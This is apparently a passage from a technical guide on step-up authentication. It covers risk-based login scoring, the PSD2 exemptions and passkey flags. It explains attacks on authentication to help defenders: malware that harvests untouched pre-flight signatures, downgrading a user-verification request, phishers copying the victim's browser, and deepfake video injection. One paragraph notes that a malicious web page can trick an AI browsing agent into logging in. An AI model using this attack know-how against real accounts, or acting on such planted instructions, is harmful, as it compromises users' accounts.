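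The security company MWR CyberSec found a related gap in a commonly used AWS policy. The web console required the user's existing MFA device at login, but the API let someone with only a long-term key register another device and then use it to pass MFA. Every interface should therefore make the check for adding an authenticator at least as strong as the checks on the operations it unlocks.

A broad elevation requires one check and then covers actions that the user did not have in mind. In an example from AWS's guide, a user passes MFA to take on a role that can perform any operation on one database table, so a single code covers both reading a record and deleting the table. AWS states that it makes no further MFA checks once the user has the role, and the role's credentials contain no MFA information that a later rule could test. Temporary credentials from AWS's other method, used above to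 terminate a server, do contain it, so an administrator who wants a check on each operation has to choose that method.

RFC 9470 reduces this problem but does not remove it. Until 09:58, the payroll employee's new token will work for any other payroll operation that accepts a security-key login less than 600 seconds old. A malicious script in her browser could use it to change the salary account again. A shorter `max_age` gives the script less time, but only an approval tied to one specific transaction would prevent the second change.

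A user can also get stuck in a loop, logging in correctly and then being asked to log in again. This can happen if a login server ignores `acr_values` and keeps issuing tokens from password logins for an API that requires a security key, so Bertocci and Campbell recommend that the server return an error instead. Very short limits on login age can also cause a loop. One of their sample challenges has a `max_age` of five seconds. If the login server's clock runs ten seconds behind the API's, every login will look at least ten seconds old when the new token arrives, and every retry will fail. An API with a short limit needs to allow for clock differences and slow connections.

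In Entra, if an administrator protects an action with a policy that is switched off or in report-only mode, nobody can satisfy the policy, and users get repeated login requests. If the protected action is editing login policies, the administrator can't fix the mistake in the usual way. Microsoft provides a separate link to the settings page for this, and advises companies to exclude an emergency account from the policy in case everyone gets locked out. Because that account bypasses the policy, the company has to secure it by other means.

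If a client obtains a new token in response to a challenge and the API refuses again for the same reason, the client should stop retrying and show an error. This limit also helps against a hostile API, since Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious resource server could abuse its ability to trigger login prompts.

Some clients can't respond to a challenge. Microsoft Graph PowerShell, a command-line tool for administrators, can send the user to log in again, but another Microsoft tool, Azure PowerShell, fails when it attempts a protected action. Creating a new terms-of-use page in Entra's administration site also fails, and Microsoft's workaround is to remove the protection temporarily. When a scheduled script is challenged, there may be nobody present to log in. A company that doesn't check which programs call an operation before protecting it may have to remove the protection to keep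 them running.

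## Deciding when to ask: risk scores and exemptions

A service with a fixed list of sensitive operations treats every attempt at a given operation the same way. The payroll employee has to touch her security key to change her salary account, whether the request comes from her office or from a rented server in a country she has never visited. In risk-based authentication, the service also checks the circumstances of a request and demands more proof only when they are unusual. Services mostly use it at login, to catch people who have the right password but do not own the account.

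Risk-based authentication protects people who never set up a second factor, which is most people. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook in 2021. Large services seldom publish their methods, so *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) studied eight popular ones from the outside. Three studies used real login data, from LinkedIn (2014–15), Google (2017–18) and the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor (2020–21). These studies explain the method well, but their numbers apply to the attackers of those years.

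### Signals and thresholds

At each login, the service records the IP address (the number that identifies the visitor's internet connection), from which it can tell the internet provider and usually the country. It also records the user agent, a line of text with the browser's name, version and operating system, and may use the time of the login. It calculates a risk score from these and compares it with two thresholds. The service lets the person in if the score is below the lower threshold, blocks the login if it is above the upper one, and issues a challenge, such as a code sent by text message, if it is in between.

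In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) judge a signal by how well it separates account owners from thieves, whether a thief can learn it from one visit to a fake login page, and how hard it is to copy. A fake page captures the IP address and the user agent. The user agent is trivial to copy because it is only text that the browser sends. Getting an IP address from the victim's own provider takes more effort, such as gaining access to an infected computer on the same network. The time between logins is hard to learn from one visit, but in LinkedIn's data it differed little between owners and thieves.

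### Deriving the score

Freeman and colleagues, two of whom worked at LinkedIn, start from a login with a correct password. Call the account u and the observed features x. The service wants to compare the probability that this login is an attack with the probability that it is legitimate. Bayes' theorem turns that comparison into quantities that a service can try to estimate:

```
P(attack | x, u)     P(x, u | attack)     P(attack)
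----------------  =  ----------------  x  ---------
P(legit | x, u)      P(x, u | legit)      P(legit)
```

The last fraction is the same for every login, so the service can include it in the threshold. The fraction before it is a likelihood ratio. If the service knew both probabilities in that ratio exactly, comparing the ratio with the threshold would catch at least as many attacks as any other rule that challenged the same number of legitimate users.

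The service has to estimate them from little data, because a user may have used a particular address with a particular browser only once. To simplify the estimate, Freeman and colleagues assume that the features are independent of each other, which is not quite true because mobile browsers are more common on mobile networks. They also assume that an attacker's network and device do not depend on whose account is being attacked. This fits an attacker trying a list of leaked passwords, but not one who imitates the victim.

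The service still needs the probability that an attacker uses a given network, and it has few recorded attacks to count. A second use of Bayes' theorem replaces this with the network's share of all logins, multiplied by its reputation, meaning how likely a login from that network is to be abusive. A service without reputation data can treat all values as equally suspicious and drop that term, as Wiefling and colleagues did in most of their tests. The score is then:

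```
            P(network)            P(device)          P(u | attack)
score = ------------------ x ------------------ x  -------------
        P(network | u)       P(device | u)          P(u | legit)
```

The numerator of each feature's fraction is that value's share of all logins on the site, which estimates the chance that a stranger would have it. The denominator is its share of this user's past logins. The last fraction is the prior, which compares the user's share of attacks with her share of legitimate logins. If the service assumes that attackers pick all accounts equally often, the prior equals the average number of logins per user divided by the number of times she has logged in. Someone who logs in a tenth as often as average therefore starts with a score ten times as high. A social network could also raise the prior for accounts with many followers.

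### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user logs in as often as the average user, so her prior is 1. Her home provider carries 1% of all logins on the site and 60% of hers. Her type of laptop accounts for 5% of all logins and 90% of hers. A thief uses a different provider and a different type of device, each as common on the site as hers. From her history, the service estimates only a 0.1% chance that she would use that provider and a 0.2% chance that she would use that type of device.

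| Login | Network | Device | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network, usual laptop | 0.01 / 0.60 = 0.017 | 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056 | 0.0009 |
| Usual network, new device | 0.017 | 0.05 / 0.002 = 25 | 0.42 |
| New network, usual laptop | 0.01 / 0.001 = 10 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| New network, new device | 10 | 25 | 250 |

The last score is 270,000 times the first. If the service challenges logins that score above 0.1 and blocks those above 1,000, the user needs only her password at home and faces a challenge in the other three cases. If it raises the challenge threshold to 1, she can log in from her laptop while traveling without a challenge, but a thief who copies her laptop's user agent also avoids the challenge.

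The user has never used the new network, so a plain count would give it a probability of zero in her history, and computing the score would require dividing by zero. Smoothing avoids this by reserving some probability for unseen values. If the history holds N logins and the service allows for M unseen values, a value that occurred c times gets probability c/(N + M) and each unseen value gets 1/(N + M). For example, after nine logins from nine addresses, with M set to 3, each known address gets 1/12 instead of 1/9, and each unseen address also gets 1/12.

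A new address from the user's own provider should count as less suspicious than one from a new country, so Freeman and colleagues group addresses by organisation, network and country, and fall back on the smallest group that has any history. Their first setting allowed for only one unseen address per group. In their illustration, this made a login from a new country half as likely as one from the most familiar provider, a gap they thought far too small. Changing the setting to allow for as many unseen addresses as known ones raised the share of takeovers caught from 43% to 88%, at a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate logins.

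### What the score caught at LinkedIn and Telenor

Freeman and colleagues built login histories from the second half of 2014 and tested the score on the first half of 2015. They used about 300,000 legitimate logins, one real botnet attack (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers), and accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. They also simulated four attackers who knew the password and imitated the victim to different degrees. The best version of the score also used reputation data and gave the features different weights. With 10% of legitimate logins flagged, it caught these shares:

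| Attacker | What he copies | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Script on a rented server | Nothing | 100% |
| Simulated botnet | Nothing, but varies address and browser | 99% |
| Researcher | Victim's country | 99% |
| Phisher | Victim's country and exact browser | 74% |
| Real botnet, January 2015 | Unknown | 95% |
| Real compromised accounts | Unknown | 77% |

A much simpler rule, flagging any login from a country the user had not logged in from before, stopped 99% of the real botnet's attempts and flagged under 4% of legitimate logins. But it would have caught only about 7% of the compromised accounts. That comparison is biased toward the score, because LinkedIn already used a country check and these accounts were compromised by thieves who had got past it.

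Suppose that one in 10,000 logins with a correct password comes from a thief. A risk score that flags 77% of thieves and 10% of account owners would then flag about 1,300 owners for every thief. Blocking all of these logins would lock out too many owners, so a service has to answer most high scores with a challenge that the owner can pass.

Wiefling and colleagues tested the simpler score on a far larger set of records, from Telenor's login service for billing, cloud storage and other products. It covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts over a year. They replayed each successful login in order, calculated the score from the history up to that point, and counted how often the owner would have faced a prompt. For users with twelve past logins, the median number of logins per prompt was:

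| Attackers caught | Random attacker abroad or at home | Attacker with an address in the victim's country | Attacker who also copies likely browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Telenor's security team had also confirmed 87 real takeovers in that year. A threshold that caught 68 of them (78%) prompted owners with twelve past logins about once every six logins. Catching 90% would have required a prompt at every login, which is no better for the user than ordinary two-factor authentication. The sample is small and leaves out takeovers that nobody noticed.

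Risk-based authentication can often prompt users for more proof, although Wiefling and colleagues conclude that it rarely does. The average Telenor user logged in only 3.8 times in the year, and with so short a history, catching 99% of the attackers who copy likely browsers meant a prompt at every second login. People who logged in once a week or less would have been prompted almost every time. The score works best for daily users, whose histories are long and recent.

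Reputation data helped in one study and hurt in the other. When Freeman and colleagues removed LinkedIn's reputation scores, the share of simulated phishers caught fell from 74% to 19%. Wiefling and colleagues built their scores from failed logins at Telenor, and prompts to legitimate users increased. They think the attackers had chosen popular browsers, which made legitimate users of the same browsers look suspicious. LinkedIn's scores came from an internal system that rated IP addresses and browsers. Even these scores reduced detection of the real botnet from 99% to 95%, presumably because it used addresses with a clean record.

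### How well the challenge works

The score only decides who gets a challenge. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured how well these challenges worked at Google. They matched records of stolen passwords and known attackers with Google's login records from early 2018. The matches included 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers who had collected passwords in bulk, and 453 to attackers who had singled out their victims. The last column below gives the share of challenges that users passed when logging in from an unfamiliar device and network.

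| Challenge | Bots stopped | Bulk phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Passed by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | No figure | 5% |
| Name the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% | 66% |
| Name the recovery phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% | 65% |
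| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | No figure | 77% |

Security keys stopped every attack in the data, but few attackers faced one, and the margin of error is more than 25 percentage points. The figures for targeted attackers who had to name an email address or phone number are about as uncertain.

Questions about what a user knows stopped most bots, but phishers could put the same questions on the fake page. Some phishing attempts failed because the victims had forgotten the answers. The failure rates count everyone who did not complete the challenge, including bots that were only checking whether a password worked, so the table probably overstates how well the challenges would stop a bot that tried to pass them.

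Google's software picked the strongest challenge that the account owner should have been able to pass, and did not let anyone who failed it switch to a weaker one. Otherwise, a thief could have declined the phone prompt and chosen to name the last login location instead.

In every phishing case that Google challenged, a login from a country new to the account triggered the challenge. The 99% figure for phone prompts therefore covers only challenged phishers, and Google might not have challenged a phisher who used a connection in the victim's country. Across all the accounts phishers tried, including those that never received a challenge, Google kept them out of 92%.

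The challenges also inconvenienced legitimate users. Only 48% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, although 97% of the users got in within a week, often by going back to a device or network that Google already recognized. Among people who faced only a password, 96% got in within a week. Some of the 3% of challenged users who did not get in may not have tried again, and a few may have been thieves. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, explain why Google did not challenge every login. In an experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged, and 34% could not recall their secondary email address.

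A failed step-up check during a session disrupts the user less than a failed login. The payroll employee who has left her security key at home can't change her salary account that day, but she can still read her payslips. A service can therefore set a stricter threshold for a sensitive operation than for the login itself. The three studies measured logins, so they don't show how well such scores work inside a session.

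### Imitation, agents and unusual users

The score relies on the attacker not knowing what the victim's logins look like. In a 2018 talk, Google engineer Milka reported that attackers had begun collecting the data that services use for risk profiles. In Freeman and colleagues' simulation, about a quarter of phishers got past the score by copying the victim's browser and country. Malware on the victim's laptop doesn't have to copy anything, because its requests already come from the victim's device and network.

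Wiefling and colleagues propose a signal that is harder to fake than an IP address. The server sends a small message to the device and times the reply. A thief on another continent can rent an IP address in the victim's city, but the messages still have to travel to him and back, which adds a delay he can't remove. To avoid it, he would need a device in the area. The signal doesn't help against malware on the victim's laptop.

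The formula also applies when an AI agent operates a browser for a user. If the agent runs in her own browser on her own laptop, its login gets her usual score of 0.0009, whether she asked for the login or a malicious web page tricked the agent into it. If the agent runs on a cloud company's servers, its login comes from a new network and a new device and scores 250, like the thief's. Once she has passed a few challenges for it, the cloud company's network becomes part of her history, so a thief who rents a server from the same company also looks more familiar. The score measures how familiar the network and device are, which doesn't show that the user herself is there.

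For the same reason, honest people with unusual habits get more prompts. A traveller with her usual laptop scores 0.56, 600 times her score at home. Someone who uses a privacy tool that hides her network and browser may look new at every login, so she never builds the history that would lower her score. If attackers use the same tool's addresses, the addresses' bad reputation raises her score too. Deleting old records to protect privacy also leads to more prompts. At Telenor, with a strict threshold and less than six months of history, even daily users faced a prompt at almost every login.

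Temoshok and colleagues require services that use fraud signals to check whether the signals work, find and reduce any harm to groups of users, and include the signals in their privacy risk assessment. A sensible check would be to compare how often travellers, infrequent users and people on shared networks face a challenge, and how often they fail it.

### Can a low score replace a factor?

Temoshok and colleagues allow fraud signals, such as a login from an unexpected country, to trigger extra checks at all three assurance levels. But these signals cannot change a login's assurance level or replace an authentication factor. If the payroll employee logs in with only a password from her usual desk and laptop, she still can't perform an operation that requires AAL2, however low her risk score.

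European payment law allows a low score to do more. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, generally requires two factors for electronic payments (strong customer authentication), and for remote payments it also requires a link between the approval and the exact amount and payee. Its technical rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), exempt some remote payments that the provider judges to be low-risk. The provider must meet three conditions:

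- Its fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate.
- The amount is at or below the limit that goes with that rate.
- A real-time analysis of the payment finds nothing suspicious, such as unusual spending or, as Lexaris quotes the rule, "unusual information about the payer's device/software access".

The reference rates appear in the European Banking Authority (EBA) draft *RTS on SCA and CSC* (2017). Later EBA guidance on the adopted rules repeats the card rates for the two lower limits.

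| Largest payment without strong authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and loses €500,000 of it to fraud. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may let low-risk payments of up to €250 through without a second factor. If fraud rises to €700,000, the rate becomes 0.07% and the limit falls to €100. According to Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 Risk and Reward* (2017), written about the draft rules, a provider loses the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the reference rate. The Commission's rules require providers to record their fraud figures at least quarterly.

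This gives a provider a reason to improve its scoring, because a lower fraud rate lets more customers pay without a prompt. But the rate can be low even when fraud on exempt payments is high. Consult Hyperion describes it as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that kind, including those made with strong authentication. If €900 million of a provider's payments pass strong authentication with 0.02% fraud, and another €100 million skip it with 0.3% fraud, the overall rate is 0.048%. That still allows the €250 limit, although fraud on the exempt payments is five times the reference rate. Consult Hyperion also notes that a provider can have many small frauds and still qualify, because the rate is based on value.

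The European rule is easier to defend for payments than for other operations because the amount caps the loss on each payment and a bank can refund money. The damage has no similar cap when a thief registers his own security key or deletes a company's backups, so NIST's stricter rule suits those operations better.

PSD2 is due to be replaced by a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. DLA Piper's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026) dates the provisional political agreement to 27 November 2025, and Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) dates the final agreed text to 26 April 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, the compromise keeps strong customer authentication and gives more detail on how the risk exemption should apply.

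Clifford Chance expected the regulation to be officially published by early summer 2026, but Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected publication in the second half of the year and compliance to be required in the first half of 2028. Finologee, which sells software to banks, says most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so if that happened in December 2026, most of it would apply from September 2028. Sartor and Orban expect new technical standards on strong authentication and its exemptions a year after entry into force, and these could change the fraud rates and limits. Until the new rules apply, providers work under PSD2 and the thresholds above.

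## Proving that someone is there and proving who it is

A fixed rule or a risk score determines when a service asks for more proof, but how useful that proof is depends on the method. Passkeys provide the most detailed proof because every response includes the authenticator's record of whether somebody touched it and whether it checked a PIN or biometric.

Two standards describe how passkeys work. *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C, 2026), covers the exchange between a website and the browser. The Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), from the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group, covers the messages between a computer and a separate authenticator, such as a security key.

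WebAuthn Level 3 became a finished standard on 25 August 2026. Level 2 dates to April 2021, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. CTAP 2.3 came out in February 2026, and one of CTAP's editors reports on the blog self-issued that it has no breaking changes from version 2.2. FIDO Alliance's *Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP)* (2026), dated 29 May, is a working draft of version 2.3.1.

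### A passkey login, step by step

When the payroll employee registered her security key, it generated a key pair for the login server's domain, `login.example`. The server stored the public key, and the private key stayed in the device. When the payroll API demands a fresh login at 09:48, these steps follow:

1. The login server sends her browser a random challenge, the domain name that the passkey belongs to (the relying party ID, or RP ID), and a setting for whether to check a PIN or biometric.
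2. The browser checks that the page it has open may use that RP ID.
3. The browser writes a short text, called the client data, with the challenge and the page's origin. The origin is the site's address as the browser sees it, and the page cannot change it.
4. The browser computes a 32-byte hash of the client data and sends it to the security key with the RP ID.
5. The security key looks for a passkey with exactly that RP ID and waits for a touch, and for a PIN if the request includes one.
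6. The security key writes its own record, called the authenticator data, adds the hash to the end and signs the whole with the private key.
7. The browser sends the client data, the authenticator data and the signature to the server.

The client data for this login would look like this, with the challenge shortened:

```
{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"mR7xQ2...",
 "origin":"https://login.example","crossOrigin":false}
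```

The server compares the challenge in the response with the one it just sent, so an attacker can't replay an old response. It checks that the origin is one of its own addresses. It also checks that the type is `webauthn.get`, so nobody can pass off a registration signature as a login. It then checks the authenticator data and verifies the signature with the stored public key.

Suppose a phisher lures the employee to `paylogin.test` and forwards a genuine challenge from the login server. If his page asks for a passkey for `login.example`, her browser refuses because the page belongs to another domain. If it asks for one for `paylogin.test`, her security key doesn't hold one. The phisher could write a browser that misreports the page's origin, but he would have to run it on his own computer, and he does not have her key.

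The security key can't check the origin, because it receives only a hash of the data containing the origin. The protection against phishing therefore depends on a trustworthy browser. Malware on the employee's computer can send the key any hash with the RP ID `login.example`, and if she touches the key, it produces a valid signature.

A page at `login.example.com` may use either that name or `example.com` as its RP ID, but not `com`. WebAuthn Level 3 also lets a company publish a list of other domains that may use its passkeys, such as its country-specific domains. Each domain on the list needs the same protection as the main site, since anyone who takes it over can ask for the company's passkeys there.

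### Reading the authenticator data

In an ordinary login, the security key signs 69 bytes, made up of 37 bytes of authenticator data and the 32-byte hash of the client data.

| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Site hash | 32 bytes | SHA-256 hash of the RP ID |
| Flags | 1 byte | Up to eight yes-or-no answers |
| Counter | 4 bytes | A number that rises with each signature, or zero if the authenticator keeps no count |

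Each flag is one bit of the flags byte, which MDN's *Authenticator data* describes. Bit 0 (value 1) records user presence, and bit 2 (value 4) records user verification. Bit 3 (value 8) marks a passkey that may sync to other devices, and bit 4 (value 16) marks one that is currently backed up. Bits 6 and 7 indicate whether extra data follows the counter.

Programmers usually write the byte as a hexadecimal number, which starts with `0x`. In `0x1D`, the 1 stands for 16 and the D for 13, so the byte equals 29, or 16 + 8 + 4 + 1.

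| Byte | Binary | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0x01` | 00000001 | 1 | Somebody touched the authenticator |
| `0x05` | 00000101 | 1 + 4 | Somebody touched it, and it checked a PIN or biometric |
| `0x1D` | 00011101 | 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 | The same as `0x05`, with a synced passkey |
| `0x15` | 00010101 | 1 + 4 + 16 | Invalid, because it marks a passkey as backed up that can't have a backup |

The counter helps a server notice a copied key. If the server has stored 41 for the employee's key and the next login arrives with 42, the login looks normal. If a login arrives with 41 or less, two copies of the key may be in use. W3C calls this a signal, not proof, because two responses that arrive out of order look the same. The mismatch also doesn't show which copy is the thief's.

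In the payroll exchange, only the login server receives these bytes. The payroll API reads the `acr` label in the access token, so if the login server gives the same label to `0x01` and `0x05`, the API can't determine whether the key checked a PIN.

### User presence and user verification

A test of user presence gives a yes or no based on a simple physical interaction with the authenticator, usually a touch, which anyone can perform. User verification is meant to distinguish one user from another. The authenticator itself authorizes the use of a key, for example after checking a PIN, password or fingerprint. This check happens on the user's side, and the service receives only a bit indicating whether the user was verified.

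A passkey login with `0x01` therefore proves one factor, something held. With `0x05`, it proves two.

Typing a PIN on the computer verifies the user but does not show that she is present, because malware that has recorded the PIN could enter it too. CTAP requires a security key to collect a separate touch whenever a request asks for one, even if the computer still has authorization from an earlier PIN entry. The key must wait at least 10 seconds for the touch, and the FIDO Alliance considers 30 seconds reasonable.

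For smart cards and other authenticators without a button or sensor, putting the card on a wireless reader or into a slot counts as presence for up to 120 seconds. This covers only one request that needs presence, and after that the person has to remove the card and present it again. The presence bit shows that somebody presented the card within the last two minutes, but that person may have walked away since.

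### Asking for verification and checking the answer

The service chooses one of three settings for user verification. With `required`, the login must fail if the authenticator can't verify the user. With `preferred`, the authenticator verifies the user if it can, and the login succeeds either way. With `discouraged`, the service asks the authenticator not to verify the user, which spares them an extra step.

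The default is `preferred`. A service that never changes it will receive `0x05` from some users and `0x01` from others, and will accept both. That may be good enough for viewing payslips, but changing a salary account calls for `required`.

A service can also request verification but fail to check that it took place. Suppose a thief has stolen the employee's password and her security key, but does not know the key's PIN. The server sends `required` to the thief's computer, where he changes it to `discouraged` before the browser reads it. He touches the key, and it returns a valid signature with `0x01`. A server that checks only the signature lets him in. If the server also checks the verification bit, it rejects the login, and he can't change the bit because it is part of the signed data. As with `max_age` in an OAuth request, the server has to check the response.

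Even a genuine verification bit can be misleading the first time it appears. Suppose the employee registered a security key without a PIN. A thief who steals the key can set a PIN, type it and send the server `0x05`. W3C therefore has the server record whether a passkey has been used with verification before. Until it has, the server must not count the bit as a factor, and it should ask for another factor of similar strength before it starts counting the bit.

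### Signatures made without a touch

A security key can also sign without anyone touching it. Suppose the employee has two keys plugged in and the login server sends a list of the passkeys it would accept. The browser has to find out which key holds one of them before asking her to touch it, so it sends each key a trial request, called a pre-flight, with the presence test switched off. A key that holds a listed passkey returns a signature, and one that doesn't returns an error. The flags byte returned with the signature is `0x00`, or `0x04` if the computer also supplied proof of a correct PIN.

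A browser uses these signatures only to find the right key. But malware on her computer can talk to the key directly, put the hash for a genuine login into a pre-flight request and send the signature to the login server. The signature is valid, and only the zero in the presence bit shows that nobody touched the key. A server that doesn't check this bit can accept a login made while the employee was at lunch and her key was still in the laptop.

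W3C requires servers to check the presence bit at every login but makes an exception for one kind of registration. A browser that already has the user's consent may create a passkey without another prompt, for example after a password login, and the presence bit may then be zero. Since a new passkey gives lasting access to an account, a service that requires a step-up check before adding one should use an ordinary registration instead.

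### Whose finger, whose PIN

The verification bit is strong evidence that the user is not a stranger who has only the device. It is weaker evidence of who the user is when several people can pass the device's check.

If a mother keeps her bank passkey on a family tablet and her son enters the PIN, the bank receives the same flags as when she enters it. W3C treats people who share an authenticator as a single user, so this is not a failure under its standard, though the bank may object if he makes a payment.

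If a woman adds her husband's fingerprint to her phone so that he can answer it while she drives, his finger may also unlock her passkeys. The response sent to the website does not include how many fingers are enrolled or whether someone recently added one. Each extra finger also makes a false match more likely. If each enrolled finger had a false match rate of one in 10,000, NIST's limit, a stranger who made five attempts would get in about 0.05% of the time with one finger enrolled and 0.25% with five.

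A synced passkey works on any device that receives a copy. If a customer's passkey syncs from her phone to an old tablet with the PIN 1234, the bank will receive `0x1D` from both, and the weaker check on the tablet will count as much as the one on the phone. The bank's record that this passkey has passed verification before also applies to the tablet, because the record is tied to the passkey, not the device.

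User verification is more useful when someone else is holding an unlocked phone. If the bank accepts presence alone, that person can tap to approve. With user verification set to `required`, the phone has to check a PIN or biometric for that request, even though the screen is already unlocked. This stops a thief who snatched the phone while the owner was using it, but not one who first watched her type her PIN, since phones commonly accept the PIN when a fingerprint fails. The verification bit is the same for both methods, so a bank can't use it to require a fingerprint.

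In each case, the service receives confirmation that the authenticator's local check passed, but not the person's name. According to W3C, two or more verified logins with the same passkey indicate the same user, though that "user" may be more than one person. Temoshok and colleagues similarly describe authentication as reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the same one who came before. The link to a named person comes from registration, for example when an employer gives a security key to an employee it has already identified.

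### Authentication intent and synced keys at AAL3

AAL3 requires an explicit response from the user each time she authenticates. NIST calls this authentication intent, and it is close to WebAuthn's user presence. With this requirement, malware on an administrator's computer can use her security key only when she touches it. AAL3 is meant to withstand attackers with more skill and money than the lower levels assume, and such attackers can be expected to get malware onto her computer.

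A fingerprint check can show intent because the user has to put her finger on a sensor. A camera can recognize her face while she is looking at something else on the screen, so a face check needs a separate action, such as pressing a button, to show that she meant to respond.

Even an explicit response doesn't show what the user thought she was approving. W3C describes a login response as proof of the user's presence and consent, and defines consent as including "reading and understanding prompts", but no bit in the response can record whether she read or understood them. Many security keys have no screen, and their light blinks the same way for every request, so malware can wait until she expects to log in and then send its own request before the real one.

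AAL3 rules out synced passkeys because their private keys can leave the device. A thief who takes over the cloud account that syncs a passkey may be able to copy it to his own device and set the PIN there, which would let him pass both factors without touching the owner's device. If the key can't leave the device, he has to steal the device and get past its PIN or biometric check.

A service can recognize these passkeys by bit 3, which never changes after the passkey is created. A `0x05` login could therefore qualify for AAL3 if the authenticator and server meet the other requirements, but a `0x1D` login could not.

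### What attestation adds

The flags are only as trustworthy as the authenticator that sets them, and a passkey can exist entirely in software. The passkey-types programming library, published on docs.rs, defines the flags byte in a few lines of source code. A programmer could write an authenticator that generates a key pair, registers it and answers every challenge with `0x05` while nobody is there. Its signatures would be valid, and the server could not tell by itself that nobody was there.

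Attestation is evidence of what kind of authenticator created a passkey. At registration, the authenticator returns the new public key with a 16-byte number identifying its make and model. It signs both with a separate attestation key, whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The service verifies the signature, checks that it trusts the manufacturer and looks up the model, for instance in the FIDO Alliance's database. If the model always requires a real touch and never releases its keys, the service has reason to believe the flags.

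The model number doesn't show where a passkey came from without such a signature, because any software can copy the number. Some authenticators sign with the new passkey's own private key, which W3C calls self attestation, but this doesn't show where the passkey came from either.

Devices of the same model often share one attestation key, so websites can't use it to track an individual device. Companies that issue their own security keys may want to identify each one, and enterprise attestation allows this for approved domains. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes an increase from 2 to 16 approved domains in its newest security keys. Its keys for US government use remain on older firmware, 5.7.4, which has been through the government's cryptographic validation.

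Attestation happens once, at registration, and covers the device, not the person, so a service can't use it to detect that a family shares the PIN or that a thief later learned it. Its coverage also varies by format. With Android's key attestation, a secure component of the phone certifies the key, but software outside that component writes the authenticator data, including the flags.

A service for the general public may not be able to require attestation, because that would turn away customers whose authenticators don't provide it. An employer that issues security keys to its staff doesn't have this problem.

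### One-time codes and face checks

A correct code from an authenticator app shows that a person or program recently had the app's secret, or received the code from someone who did. The code doesn't record whether anyone touched the device or entered a PIN, and anyone who copies the secret can generate codes without the phone. Phishers can also relay these codes, as they can codes sent by text message.

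In a face check, a person records a short video on a phone or laptop. Liveness detection estimates whether a live person was in front of the camera, but it doesn't identify them. Face matching compares the face with a stored picture, such as a passport photo. Together, the two results can connect the visitor to a recorded identity, which a passkey can't do. Face checks are therefore useful when a service has to identify someone who doesn't yet have an authenticator.

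A face check is more vulnerable when a remote service does it than when a phone does it to unlock a passkey. To attack the phone's check, a thief needs that phone. A remote service judges a video from a device that the attacker may control, and photos of the victim's face may be online. The attacker can hold a picture, screen or mask up to the camera. He can also use an injection attack, which bypasses the camera and feeds the software a generated video (a deepfake).

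Asking the person to turn her head doesn't reliably stop this, because face-swapping software can put her face on the attacker's own moving head. The service can require an app that checks that the video comes from a real camera on an unmodified phone. The service then relies on evidence about the device, much as it does with attestation.

Reports of rising deepfake attempts do not show how often deepfakes succeed. A company that runs face checks can count the fakes it catches, but it may learn about the others only when victims complain. A better measure is to have outsiders attack the system with their own fakes, including injected video, and count how many it accepts. These results quickly become outdated, since a detector that did well in 2025 may fail against face-swapping software from 2026.

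| Response | What it shows | Can a phisher relay it? | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, `0x01` | Somebody touched the authenticator | No | The device, or malware and a touch from the owner |
| Passkey, `0x05` | The device's PIN or biometric check also passed | No | The device and its PIN, or malware and the owner's response |
| Passkey, `0x1D` | The same, on any device with a copy of the passkey | No | The same as for `0x05`, or control of the account that syncs the passkey |
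| One-time code | Somebody had the secret or saw the code | Yes | A fake site, a phone call or a copy of the secret |
| Face check | The video looked like a live person with a matching face | Sometimes, depending on the app | A convincing fake and a way to feed it in |

For a step-up check during a session, a passkey with verification set to `required` is better evidence than a code or a face check, if the server checks both the presence and verification bits. A face check adds little for the payroll employee, whose employer has already identified her and given her a key. It is more useful if she has lost the key and must prove who she is to get a replacement.

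## Tying an approval to one exact transaction

When a bank customer logs in with a passkey, the signature shows that somebody passed her phone's check, but it doesn't cover the payment she wants to make. The signature is just as valid if malware has changed the payee. Action binding makes an approval valid for one exact operation, so any change to the operation voids it. The most developed rules for action binding concern payments, where the main things to protect are the amount and the payee.

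### Dynamic linking in European law

When a customer approves a remote payment, European payment law requires strong customer authentication to produce an authentication code tied to that payment. The law calls this "dynamic linking". The code doesn't have to be a number the customer types. The European Commission (2018) names one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible techniques in the recitals to its technical rules.

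Article 5 of the rules by the European Commission sets four requirements:

- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee that she agreed to when she started the payment.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

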